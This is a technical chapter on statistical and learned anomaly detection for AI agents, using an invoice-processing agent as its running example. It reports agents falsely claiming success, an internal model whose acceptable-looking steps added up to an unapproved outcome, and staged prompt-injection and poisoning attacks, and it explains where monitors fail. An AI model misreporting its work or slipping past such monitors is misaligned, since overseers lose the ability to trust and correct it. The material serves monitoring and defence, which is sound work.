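With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the EWMA raises an alert on day 15 of the invoice series, one day before CUSUM. That difference comes from a single short series and is no reason to prefer the EWMA. The chapter calculates how many observations each method needs on average before it alerts:

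| Lasting shift in the mean | Three-sigma limits | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With one check per working day, three-sigma limits would take about two months to detect a one-sigma shift. The EWMA and CUSUM would take about two weeks and raise fewer false alarms. Three-sigma limits are faster only for large shifts. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, also found that the EWMA and CUSUM perform similarly. They advise choosing the tolerable interval between false alarms first, then the size of shift to detect quickly, and then the EWMA's λ. For an average of 500 observations between false alarms, the best λ is about 0.12 to 0.15 for a one-sigma shift and about 0.36 for a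 two-sigma shift.

These figures assume normally distributed, independent observations with a known mean and standard deviation, and agent metrics rarely meet all of these conditions. Busy hours tend to follow one another, and CUSUM adds up such a run as if it were a lasting change. A single extreme value can also trigger CUSUM. If the total had been running on day 7, that day would have added 28.5 to it. Lucas and Saccucci describe a robust EWMA that tolerates occasional outliers, and a combination of the EWMA with ordinary limits that detects both small and large shifts. Using a robust z-score alongside CUSUM gives much of the same coverage.

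### Why three sigma misleads on tokens and latency

Daily averages hide how much individual sessions vary. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. On the same problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and some runs differed by a factor of up to 30. Very high costs were much more common than under a bell curve. The more expensive problems also varied most from run to run, so a threshold based on one standard deviation for all tasks would be too tight for the hard ones and too loose for the easy ones. Invoices are probably more uniform than programming problems, but an invoice with 300 lines will still produce an unusually high cost.

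Individual model requests also vary widely. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, and response times from under a second to tens of seconds.

For example, suppose tokens per session follow a lognormal distribution, so that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 90,000 tokens, the median is only about 55,000 and the standard deviation is about 118,000. The three-sigma rule then sets the upper limit at about 444,000 tokens. About 1.8% of ordinary sessions exceed it, compared with 0.135% under a normal distribution. At 100,000 sessions a day, that is 1,800 false alarms instead of 135. The lower limit is below zero, so a session that stopped after almost no work could never trigger an alert.

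AWS's limit of five times the average would be 450,000 tokens here, which flags almost as many ordinary sessions.

Taking logarithms first restores the expected 0.135% on each side if the data are lognormal. The limits become about 2,700 and 1.1 million tokens, so the monitor can detect sessions that are too short, but a loop has to use 12 times the average before it triggers an alert. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show the same effect in blood lead data from 33 children, where one value is an outlier on the original scale but not on the logarithmic one. They also warn that a cleverly chosen transformation can hide real outliers.

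The operator can set a threshold without assuming a shape for the metric's distribution by using a percentile, such as the value that only one past session in 1,000 exceeded. Such a percentile is easy to estimate from 100,000 sessions a day but not from hourly averages, because two weeks contain only 336 of them.

Averages over many sessions come closer to a bell curve, but the operator should measure their spread between days directly. If the sessions were independent, the average of 100,000 of them would vary by only about 370 tokens from day to day. In the worked series it varied by about 3,000, because all the sessions on one day share the same mix of suppliers and the same conditions. Limits based on the smaller figure would have flagged six of the first ten days.

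### Patterns by hour and weekday

Nixon and colleagues found a daily and weekly rhythm throughout their year of data, with most traffic on weekday afternoons and evenings in universal time. An average over the whole week makes a normal Monday peak look abnormal, and can make an abnormal Sunday night look normal. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* recommends separate z-scores for each seasonal group. For hour *h* of weekday *d*, the formula is

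$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}_{d,h}}{s_{d,h}}$$

This seasonal baseline needs a lot of data because each of the 168 hours in a week has its own mean and standard deviation. Each week of data adds one value per hour, so four weeks provide only four values for each hour.

AWS's guidance for agents is to collect two to four weeks of data before setting any thresholds, because too little history causes false positives. Even four weeks is short if each hour of the week has its own baseline, because each baseline then has only four past values. With so few values, the estimated standard deviation is often far too small by chance. If the data are normally distributed, an ordinary new value falls outside the three-sigma limits about 7.5% of the time, not 0.27%. With two weeks of data, the rate is about 25%.

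The usual remedy is to share data between hours, for example by estimating one effect for each hour of the day, one for each weekday, and a common spread. AWS recommends its CloudWatch anomaly detection, which it describes as modelling trends and hourly, daily and weekly patterns. If that model shares data between hours, its error rate may be much lower than 25%. But the model trains on at most two weeks of data, so it can't use the third and fourth weeks that AWS advises collecting, though the operator can.

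Month-end is harder to account for in the invoice agent's baseline, because two weeks of history may not include one and four weeks usually include only one, which is too little to learn a monthly pattern. The operator has to enter month-end as a known condition, as in a conditional baseline, or expect an alert every month.

### Fifty metrics at once

An operator rarely watches only one metric. If each of 50 independent metrics has a 0.1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alert per check is

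$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

The 50 metrics produce an average of 1.2 false alerts a day when checked hourly. AWS advises a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three, and its CloudWatch band has a default width of two. The table applies these thresholds to 50 metrics, assuming normally distributed data and alerts in both directions.

| Threshold | False positive rate per metric | Chance of at least one false alert per check | False alerts per day, checked hourly |
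|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4.55% | 90% | about 55 |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 13% | about 3 |
| 3.29σ | 0.1% | 5% | about 1 |
| 4.26σ | 0.002% | 0.1% | one in about 42 days |

AWS names four metrics in particular: tokens per session, tool-call frequency, memory growth and cost per completed task. For one agent monitored on only these four, AWS's thresholds produce between four and five false warnings a day and a false critical alert about every four days. That is tolerable if nobody has to respond to a warning immediately. With 50 metrics, or a dozen agents with four metrics each, the two-sigma warnings become too frequent to be useful. Heavy tails cause more false alarms, especially at strict thresholds. For the lognormal token counts above, about 0.85% of ordinary sessions exceed the upper 4.26σ limit, compared with 0.001% in a normal distribution.

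The last row of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false-alert rate by the number of metrics. It works even when the metrics are related, but it makes each one less sensitive. Tokens, steps and tool calls tend to rise together, so their false alerts cluster. This lowers the chance of at least one false alert per check but leaves the average number unchanged. Operators can often drop metrics that nearly duplicate others, or require two breaches in a row where an instant response isn't needed, without losing much.

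### Isolation forests

Another approach is to judge several metrics together. An isolation forest takes a small random sample of past sessions, picks a metric at random, and splits the sessions at a random value between the lowest and highest. It repeats this within each part until every session stands alone. The sequence of splits forms a tree. An unusual session usually ends up alone after fewer splits, because few others lie near it. The algorithm builds many such trees and turns the average number of splits for a session *x*, written $E(h(x))$, into a score:

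$$s(x)=2^{-E(h(x))/c(m)},\qquad c(m)=2H_{m-1}-\frac{2(m-1)}{m}$$

Here *m* is the sample size and $H_{m-1}$ is the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{m-1}$. The quantity $c(m)$ is the expected number of splits for a typical session, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A session that needs that many splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only five scores about 0.71.

The forest can find unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own. For example, 30 tool calls may be normal for a long invoice, and 60,000 tokens may be normal for a short one. A run with both is unusual because the agent resends its history with every model call, so 30 tool calls should use far more tokens. One possible explanation is that another program is using the agent's credentials to call the tools.

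However, the score has no fixed false positive rate. If the operator sets the cut-off so that 0.1% of past sessions exceed it, the monitor will raise about 100 alerts a day even when nothing is wrong. The score also doesn't show which metric was unusual, and irrelevant metrics dilute the useful ones. If thousands of sessions in the training data fell into the same loop, they form a dense group and look ordinary, though using small samples partly reduces this problem.

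### How much history to keep

Every baseline also needs a rule for when to update it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

Part of the change comes from the workload. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, requests shifted towards longer inputs and shorter outputs. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of billions of requests over four months at a large cloud provider, found that typical input and output lengths varied significantly over time. A token baseline set in winter may therefore be wrong by summer, even if nobody has changed the agent.

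Updating a baseline automatically can hide a slow fault. According to AWS, its anomaly detection can adapt to a slow, long-term trend so that nobody has to adjust the thresholds by hand. This saves work when the trend is harmless, but the detector adapts to a slow fault in the same way.

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent's average token use per invoice rise by 500 tokens a day from 90,000, with a normal daily spread of 3,000. Against a frozen baseline, the average reaches the three-sigma limit of 99,000 after 18 days. A rolling baseline that averages the previous seven days lags by only four days, so today's value is typically 2,000 tokens above it. A 28-day baseline lags by 14.5 days, or 7,250 tokens, but the trend also widens the spread within the window to about 5,000, which puts the limit about 15,000 tokens above the baseline. After 90 days the agent uses 50% more tokens than at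 the start, and neither rolling baseline is likely to have triggered more than an occasional alert.

Removing flagged days from the window does not solve this, because the slow fault is seldom flagged. It also removes normal days with extreme values, which narrows the baseline and causes more false alarms later.

The invoice company would do better with two baselines. A rolling baseline can find sudden changes, while CUSUM compares recent averages with a fixed reference that a person has approved. The company should change that reference only deliberately, for example after accepting the extra checks in a new version. On day 16 of the worked series, it would then either set a new reference of about 94,000 tokens or make a repair. As a backstop, AWS adds a monitor on each agent's bill, which can catch slow increases that operational metrics miss.

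## Detecting abnormal sequences of actions

A baseline for numerical metrics describes a session by its totals, so two sessions with the same number of calls, tokens and errors look identical even if one of them diverted a payment. In the earlier example, the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details, releases a payment and restores the old details, and all three calls succeed. Checking neighbouring pairs of calls doesn't help much either, because bank details can legitimately change before or after a payment, depending on when the supplier announces that it has moved banks. To detect the diversion, a monitor must still have the first change in memory when the third call arrives.

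A harmful session, such as one that pays a forged invoice, may leave latency and error rates unchanged. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that used only operational measurements, such as duration, token counts and tool failures. When they planted false information in the agents' database, the detector classified 52.3% of sessions correctly on a test set that was half normal, where guessing would score about 50%. It scored 94.3% on an attack that lured agents into following one deceptive link after another, because that attack wastes time and tokens.

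Success rates also don't show how an agent reaches its result. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) gives the example of two agents that both complete 90% of their tasks. One explores and then acts, while the other alternates between planning and exploring until it finds the right action by chance. The second is more likely to fail when its tasks change.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose individual steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

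### Learning what a normal sequence looks like

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a small neural network that checks whether an agent's steps fit the task and follow a plausible order. Advani first tried a simpler method. He converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then averaged the embeddings across the trajectory and applied standard outlier detectors, including an isolation forest. The best detector had an F1 of only 0.69. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are. Averaging dilutes one bad step among many good ones. It also discards the order of the steps, so the three calls around the diverted payment have the same average in any sequence.

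Trajectory Guard has two branches. One converts the embedding of the task into a vector of 128 numbers. The other is a recurrent autoencoder. Its encoder reads the steps one at a time and updates a running summary, also 128 numbers long, and its decoder then tries to recreate the original steps from that summary. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

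The contrastive loss teaches the network which steps belong to which task. For a task vector *t*, the summary $s^+$ of its own trajectory and the summary $s^-$ of a trajectory from another task, it is

$$\max\left(0,\;d(t,s^+)-d(t,s^-)+1\right)$$

where *d* is distance. The loss reaches zero when the task is closer to its own trajectory than to the other one by at least 1. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original steps and the recreated ones. The decoder learns to recreate common sequences, so an unusual order tends to produce a larger error. If the invoice agent began exporting the supplier list, the mismatch with its task should show up in the contrastive part. Restoring old bank details straight after a payment is more likely to increase the reconstruction error.

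Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal trajectories from two public collections. Galileo contains plain-language commands from fields such as banking and telecoms, and AgentAlign contains structured tool calls. To make anomalies, he had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal trajectories, such as closing a music app during a music search. The test set contained 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 altered ones. It also included 3,802 trajectories from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 184 from Who&When, a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems.

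The F1 was 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. The table combines the two and adds four language models that Advani used as judges to read each trajectory and decide whether it is anomalous.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on RAS-Eval | Recall on Who&When | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
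| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard's main advantage over the best judge was speed, not accuracy. It ran on a graphics processor for this comparison, and took 161 ms on an ordinary processor. Both losses contributed to its accuracy. F1 on the validation set fell from 0.92 to 0.82 with only the contrastive loss, and to 0.75 with only the reconstruction loss.

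The recall on RAS-Eval and Who&When is hard to interpret because neither test set contained any normal trajectories. A detector that flagged everything would score 1.00 on both.

The detector also performs worse on longer trajectories. F1 was 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten, because a summary of fixed size loses more detail as the trajectory grows. A normal invoice session has 12 tool calls, which puts it in the lower-scoring group. GPT-5 made its anomalies by inserting steps, so the altered trajectories were usually longer than the originals, and the detector may have caught some of them by length alone.

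### Locating the faulty step

When a monitor flags a whole session, someone still has to find the error in it. This can be difficult because the step that visibly fails may come well after the one that caused the problem. In *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in multi-agent systems, misreading an observation early on often led GPT and Claude models to later failures in reasoning, tool calls and the final update.

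Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed TrajAD, a language model trained to judge whether a trajectory is normal or anomalous and to identify the first faulty step. It checks the session at fixed intervals while the agent works. If it finds an error, the agent returns to the state before the faulty step and tries again. The invoice agent could withdraw a draft ledger entry this way, but it could not recall a payment that had already left the bank. The company would therefore need a check immediately before each payment.

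The training data had to include labelled errors, so the researchers built TrajBench from an existing collection of expert trajectories in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks (acting in a physical or simulated environment). They first used a model to discard examples with faulty logic, which left 34,436 of 37,625. They then altered one step in each and had a language model write the rest of the trajectory to follow from the altered step. Because they chose where to put the error, they knew its location without labelling it by hand. The errors were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers:

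- In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool.
- In an inefficient process, it finishes the task but takes a detour or repeats itself.
- In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on although the task is impossible or already complete.

The process produced 31,742 anomalous trajectories. Liu and colleagues paired each with its original, for a total of 63,484, and held back a tenth for testing. In a manual check of 500 examples, reviewers agreed with 96.2% of the error types and 94.5% of the locations.

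TrajAD was made by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on this data. It had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous trajectories, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without fine-tuning. The gap was much larger for locating errors, where TrajAD scored 53.8% and the original model 5.5%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and a description that partly matched the true error. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score around 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing.

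A version trained without any embodied tasks had a macro-F1 of 83.1% on those tasks, almost as high as the 83.8% of a model trained on all five fields, but its location score was 38.3% instead of 52.5%. A company could therefore expect the ability to detect abnormal sequences to transfer to new work better than the ability to locate the problem within them.

Training TrajAD on 50,000 examples produced better scores than training it on the full set (85.3% for macro-F1 and 61.0% for location), so a difference of a few points between two detectors may reflect the choice of training data. TrajAD may also have learned to recognise the style of the model that wrote the ends of the anomalous trajectories. The largest model tested without training for this task had only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that general-purpose models fail at the task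 regardless of scale.

### Monitoring several agents from their logs

Many deployments divide a task among several agents, for example one that reads the invoice, one that checks the supplier and one that writes the ledger entry. LumiMAS monitors such a system as a whole. It logs the start and end of each agent's work, every model call, every tool call and every error, and it uses three autoencoders to judge the resulting log:

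- The operational autoencoder reads 35 measurements for each agent's part of the session, including durations, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions.
- The text autoencoder reads an embedding of each model output.
- The combined autoencoder reads the compressed summaries that the other two produce.

Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal logs and trained separate detectors for each application they tested. Their validation and test sets each held 100 normal and 100 faulty logs. The next table gives the share of logs each method classified correctly in the main experiments. Random guessing would score 50%. LogBERT is an older detector that uses only the order of events. The judge was GPT-4o.

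| Failure | Operational | Text | Combined | LogBERT | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (the model makes up information) | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 57.4% |
| Bias | 58.6% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 50.8% | 90.7% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 71.3% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 57.2% | 70.5% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.3% | 91.0% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 54.7% |
| False information in the agents' database | 52.3% | 71.5% | 47.7% | 73.4% | 79.7% |

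No method was best for every failure. LogBERT did well when an attack changed the order of events, as the web-page attack did, and was close to chance on hallucination and bias. The judge did best on the two failures where the content of the text mattered most. Combining the signals helped on average, but the combined detector did worse than chance on the poisoned database, where the text detector had found some signal. When Solomon and colleagues merged the raw measurements before compressing them, accuracy on that attack rose to 71.9%, but the detector got worse at finding hallucination and bias.

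Harmless changes to an application can also make this kind of detector flag most normal sessions. After the researchers added a weather tool to a travel-planning application, the false positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. If the invoice company gives its agent a new tool, it should expect to retrain the detector before relying on its alerts. The whole retraining process took only about 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor, but it needs enough normal sessions with the new tool.

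### False success

An agent may fail at a task and report that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. The invoice agent might report that it has entered an invoice that is not in the ledger. Its session ends without an error, and the company may learn of the problem only when the supplier complains.

The main data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so it detects a failure whatever the agent claims. Of 9,876 sessions with models from eight families, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the agents' last messages for words and phrases indicating completion, such as "successfully", and classified 616 of the failures as false successes, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of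 all sessions. On a sample of 200 failures, human labels matched this classification in 91.5% of cases.

False success made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the retailer, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result. That check may have prevented false claims, but there were only 15 telecoms cases, and the tasks differed in other ways. Among models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning often included an explanation of why an action should have worked but no check that it had.

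On AppWorld, a benchmark of personal tasks such as e-mail, shopping and payments, the agents claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed sessions that Advani analysed. The figure excludes two agent designs that always report success when they finish, and sessions that ended without any report.

For tau2-bench he trained a simple text classifier. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those rare in other sessions, and passes the weighted counts to a large set of small decision trees. He compared it with five language-model judges under five prompts. The strongest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the session without the agent's last message. The next table shows what each found when it flagged a fixed share of sessions for human review.

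| Share of sessions flagged | Classifier recall | Classifier precision | Judge recall | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

When each flagged 10% of sessions, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the judge 13%, although half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. But the recall and precision in the table imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test sessions and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of its false successes by flagging a tenth of the sessions, so the fivefold difference in recall exaggerates the classifier's advantage. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the proportion of failures. The classifier was still clearly better on this measure, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, compared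 with 0.64 for the judge.

The judges did badly because they relied on how confident the agent sounded. They rated sessions in which the agent confidently claimed completion as more successful than those in which it admitted failure, even though both had failed. When Advani asked them to separate false successes from honest failures, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Removing the last message helped only a little, and neither a checklist nor the full task specification raised any judge's AUROC above 0.65.

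AppWorld agents write no closing message, but the judges made a similar mistake with them by treating longer sequences of calls as evidence of success. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54. A classifier trained on the same sequences reached 0.95 because it learned to detect a common pattern in which agents read data repeatedly, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished.

The tau2-bench classifier depends heavily on the vocabulary of its training data. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC dropped to about 0.67. A simpler version recovered to 0.79 to 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. Advani tested the classifier only on false and true successes, so its false positive rate on honest failures is unknown.

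For the invoice company, a database query would work better than either method. After each session, the monitor can check whether the ledger contains the entry the agent claims to have made. Advani likewise recommends checking the final state directly where mistakes have serious consequences. A classifier is more useful for claims the company cannot easily check, such as a statement that the supplier has corrected its records.

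### Learned detectors compared with model judges

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that look for explicit signals in a trajectory from monitors that interpret the trajectory based on the task and its safety requirements. These monitors usually use a language model.

| | Learned detector | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Needs training data for each application, then costs almost nothing per session | Needs no training, but uses thousands of tokens per session |
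| Delay | About 1 to 160 ms | About 0.6 to 18 seconds |
| Explanation | Usually only a score | A written reason, which may be wrong |
| Context | Knows only conditions covered by its training data and inputs | Can read new information in its prompt, but may ignore or misuse it |

The GPT-4o judge in the LumiMAS tests used between 2,200 and 6,600 tokens per session, which would come to between 220 and 660 million tokens a day at the invoice company's volume of 100,000 daily sessions. Giving the judge search tools raised its use to more than a million tokens per session and did not consistently improve its accuracy.

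The fastest judge in the LumiMAS tests took 8.4 seconds on average, 148 times as long as the combined detector's 0.057 seconds. The delay matters less for this company than that comparison suggests, because a supplier payment can wait eight seconds. But running the judge after each of 12 tool calls would add more than a minute and a half, which could be a problem if a customer were waiting for the agent to reply.

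The judges have a clear advantage in explaining what they flag, since an investigator can learn very little from a reconstruction error of 0.8. TrajAD is a partial exception because it identifies a specific step, but it needs labelled training data and a language-model call for every check, as *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out. LumiMAS uses a language model to examine and explain only the flagged sessions. Experts rated these explanations 7.3 out of 10 on average, but the model often labelled attacks as hallucinations. An operator who believed that label might correct the output and leave the attacker's access in place.

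A judge can also use context that a learned detector has never encountered. The operator can mention in the judge's prompt that a supplier API has been timing out since 9:40, but a detector would need that information as an input during training. More context does not always help. On AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.37 to 0.29 when Advani added the task, and to 0.27 when he also explained that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires changes. An attacker who hides text in an invoice can also try to influence the judge as well as the agent, because both read it.

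All the judges in these comparisons were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be more accurate. Operators can also combine the approaches. In Advani's tests, a weighted average of the classifier and the judge had an AUROC of 0.855, slightly above the 0.834 of the classifier alone on the same sessions. *AgentTether* (2026) finds the suspicious part of a trajectory with detectors that need no labelled failures, and sends only a short extract to a language model.

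### From balanced tests to rare failures

Half of the logs in the LumiMAS tests were faulty, a far higher share than in deployment. Across its seven test scenarios, the combined detector had an average precision of 0.752, a recall of 0.768 and a false positive rate of 0.267. With the invoice company's base rate of 1 in 10,000, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.768\times0.0001}{0.768\times0.0001+0.267\times0.9999}\approx0.0003$$

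or about one true alert in 3,500. The company would receive roughly 26,700 false alarms a day along with seven or eight true ones. Having a language model recheck the flagged sessions reduced the false positive rate to about 0.10 and recall to about 0.68 in a separate run. That would still leave only one true alert in about 1,500.

Trajectory Guard would do better but still not well enough. Its precision and recall on the altered trajectories imply a false positive rate of about 5%, so only about one in 550 alerts would be true. The best LumiMAS result, on a story-writing application, had a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 99%, so about one in 100 alerts would be true. But that false positive rate comes from one false alarm among 100 normal logs, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

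The failures in these tests also differ in how closely they resemble what an operator would encounter.

| Test data | Source of the failures |
|---|---|
| Altered Galileo and AgentAlign trajectories | Synthetic: GPT-5 inserted wrong steps |
| RAS-Eval | Attacks from a security benchmark, with simulated and real tools |
| Who&When | Real failures of multi-agent systems |
| TrajBench | Synthetic: a language model continued from an altered step |
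| LumiMAS attacks | Staged attacks on running applications |
| LumiMAS hallucination and bias | Real model errors, in applications designed to provoke them |
| tau2-bench and AppWorld | Real agent failures in simulated environments |

Synthetic errors are useful because their location is known, but they may be more obvious than real ones. None of the tests used sessions from a company's live deployment.

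None of the researchers deliberately varied server load or network conditions, so their false positive rates are weak evidence of how the detectors would behave on a busy day. Ten of LumiMAS's 35 operational measurements record time, and two more record tool failures. A slow supplier API would change most of these at once and probably raise the anomaly scores of thousands of harmless invoice sessions.

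## Checking whether load, network or hardware explains the deviation

A slow supplier API can double the invoice agent's tool calls only through a series of events, most of which leave a record. The operator can look for those records instead of accepting "the servers were busy" as an explanation.

### From a busy server to extra tool calls

The last link in the chain leads back to the second:

1. More requests than usual reach the supplier's API.
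2. A queue forms, because requests sometimes arrive faster than the server can answer them.
3. Some requests wait longer than the agent's software allows, and time out.
4. The software sends the request again, or the model reads the error and asks for the same call again.
5. Each retry adds a request. If the model asked for it, there is also another model call, which adds tokens.
6. After several failures, the agent may try another route, such as searching old e-mails for the supplier's bank details.
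7. The retries join the queue and make further timeouts more likely.

A simple queueing model shows how suddenly this can get out of hand. Let μ be the average number of requests the server can answer per second, and λ the average number that arrive. If arrivals and service times vary at random, the mean response time is 1/(μ − λ) seconds, and the share of requests that take longer than *t* seconds is

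$$e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$$

The table assumes that the server can answer 10 requests a second and that the agent's software times out after two seconds and retries up to three times.

| Original requests per second | Mean response time | Share that time out | Requests per second with the first retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.33 s | 0.2% | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 1.8% | 8.1 |
| 9 | 1 s | 13.5% | 10.4 |

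The server has spare capacity at nine requests a second, but retries raise the total to 10.4, more than it can answer. The queue then grows until nearly every request times out and the agent sends each one four times. Even seven original requests a second would then produce 28, so the overload can continue after demand has returned to normal. An operator who checks the original demand half an hour later may wrongly rule out load. The model assumes that the server keeps working on requests the agent has abandoned, as many servers do.

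*Silent Failures in Stateless Systems* (Nguyen, Elmroth and Bhuyan, 2025) describes the same sequence of bursts, queues and cascading timeouts in serverless computing, where a cloud provider starts small programs on demand. If no running copy of a program is free, the provider has to start one, which earlier studies found can take 16 to 166 times as long as the work itself. The paper also warns that attacks can look like ordinary load. For example, a "denial-of-wallet" attack repeatedly calls an expensive function to run up the victim's bill. An operator who finds heavy load therefore still has to check where the requests came from.

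Retry settings affect what the monitor counts. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, the software retries a failed call three times, after waits of one, two and four seconds. The model receives an error message only if all three retries fail, and it may then try a different tool. If the invoice agent's software makes four attempts at each tool call and the model makes three calls, the supplier receives 12 requests. Whether the count doubles therefore depends on which layer the monitor counts. Retries by the software add no tokens, while retries by the model do, so comparing the counts at the two layers helps locate the cause.

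A task can also run out of time before it uses all its retries. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system for generating test environments for agents, allows up to five retries of a model call, with a limit of 120 seconds per call and 300 seconds per task. If calls keep timing out, the first two attempts and the waits between attempts take about 250 seconds, so the task reaches its time limit during the third attempt.

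Retrying helps only if the problem is temporary. In the benchmark from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), timeouts are temporary by design, with an assumed 50% chance of success on each retry, and denied permissions are permanent. At that rate, five retries in a row would fail in about one of every 32 timeouts, so a long run of failures would suggest a permanent fault. During real congestion, however, failures cluster, so a long run can also have a temporary cause. The operator should therefore compare the session with others that called the same API in the same minutes. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent, notes that accumulated timeouts can push an agent into giving a final answer under time pressure, with less checking.

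Agents also differ in what they do after a failure. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) inserted errors, delays, wrong outputs and calls that never returned into 25 tasks, using three agent frameworks and two models, with three runs of each combination. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the runs with faults, 56% ended in partial degradation, where agents typically finished the task but did it much less well. One framework usually switched to another tool after a failure, while the other two more often stopped calling tools than retried. A failing API may therefore raise the number of tool calls in one agent and lower it in another.

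That experiment is weak evidence about temporary overloads. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on public bug reports, which mostly describe persistent problems, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent.

The worst consequence of a timeout for the invoice company is a duplicate payment. The agent cannot tell whether the bank carried out the first request, so a retry may pay the invoice twice. The agent can reduce this risk by attaching an idempotency key, a code that lets the server recognise a repeated request and not act on it twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the correct key in synthetic software-engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled a second key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6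 models made no mistakes. Even if load caused the retry, a duplicate payment is still a fault that needs to be repaired.

### Packet loss, rate limits and memory limits

Packet loss slows a connection even when no server is busy. The sending computer notices that a packet is missing, sends it again and reduces its speed. For older but still common methods of controlling that speed, the maximum is roughly

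$$\text{speed}\approx\frac{1.22\times\text{packet size}}{\text{round-trip time}\times\sqrt{\text{loss rate}}}$$

With packets of 1,460 bytes and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, when packet loss rises from 0.01% to 1%, maximum throughput falls from about 28 to about 3 megabits per second. A 5-megabyte scanned invoice then takes 14 seconds to transfer instead of 1.4. If the software times out after ten seconds, it will resend large scans repeatedly while short look-ups still succeed. A busy server would delay the short look-ups too.

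When the model provider rejects a request because of a rate limit, usually with error code 429, the agent's software waits before trying again. Sessions take longer but need no extra tool calls. If the retries run out, the session fails or, in some systems, continues on a substitute model that may behave differently. The company's agents may share one quota, so a loop in one agent can slow all the others.

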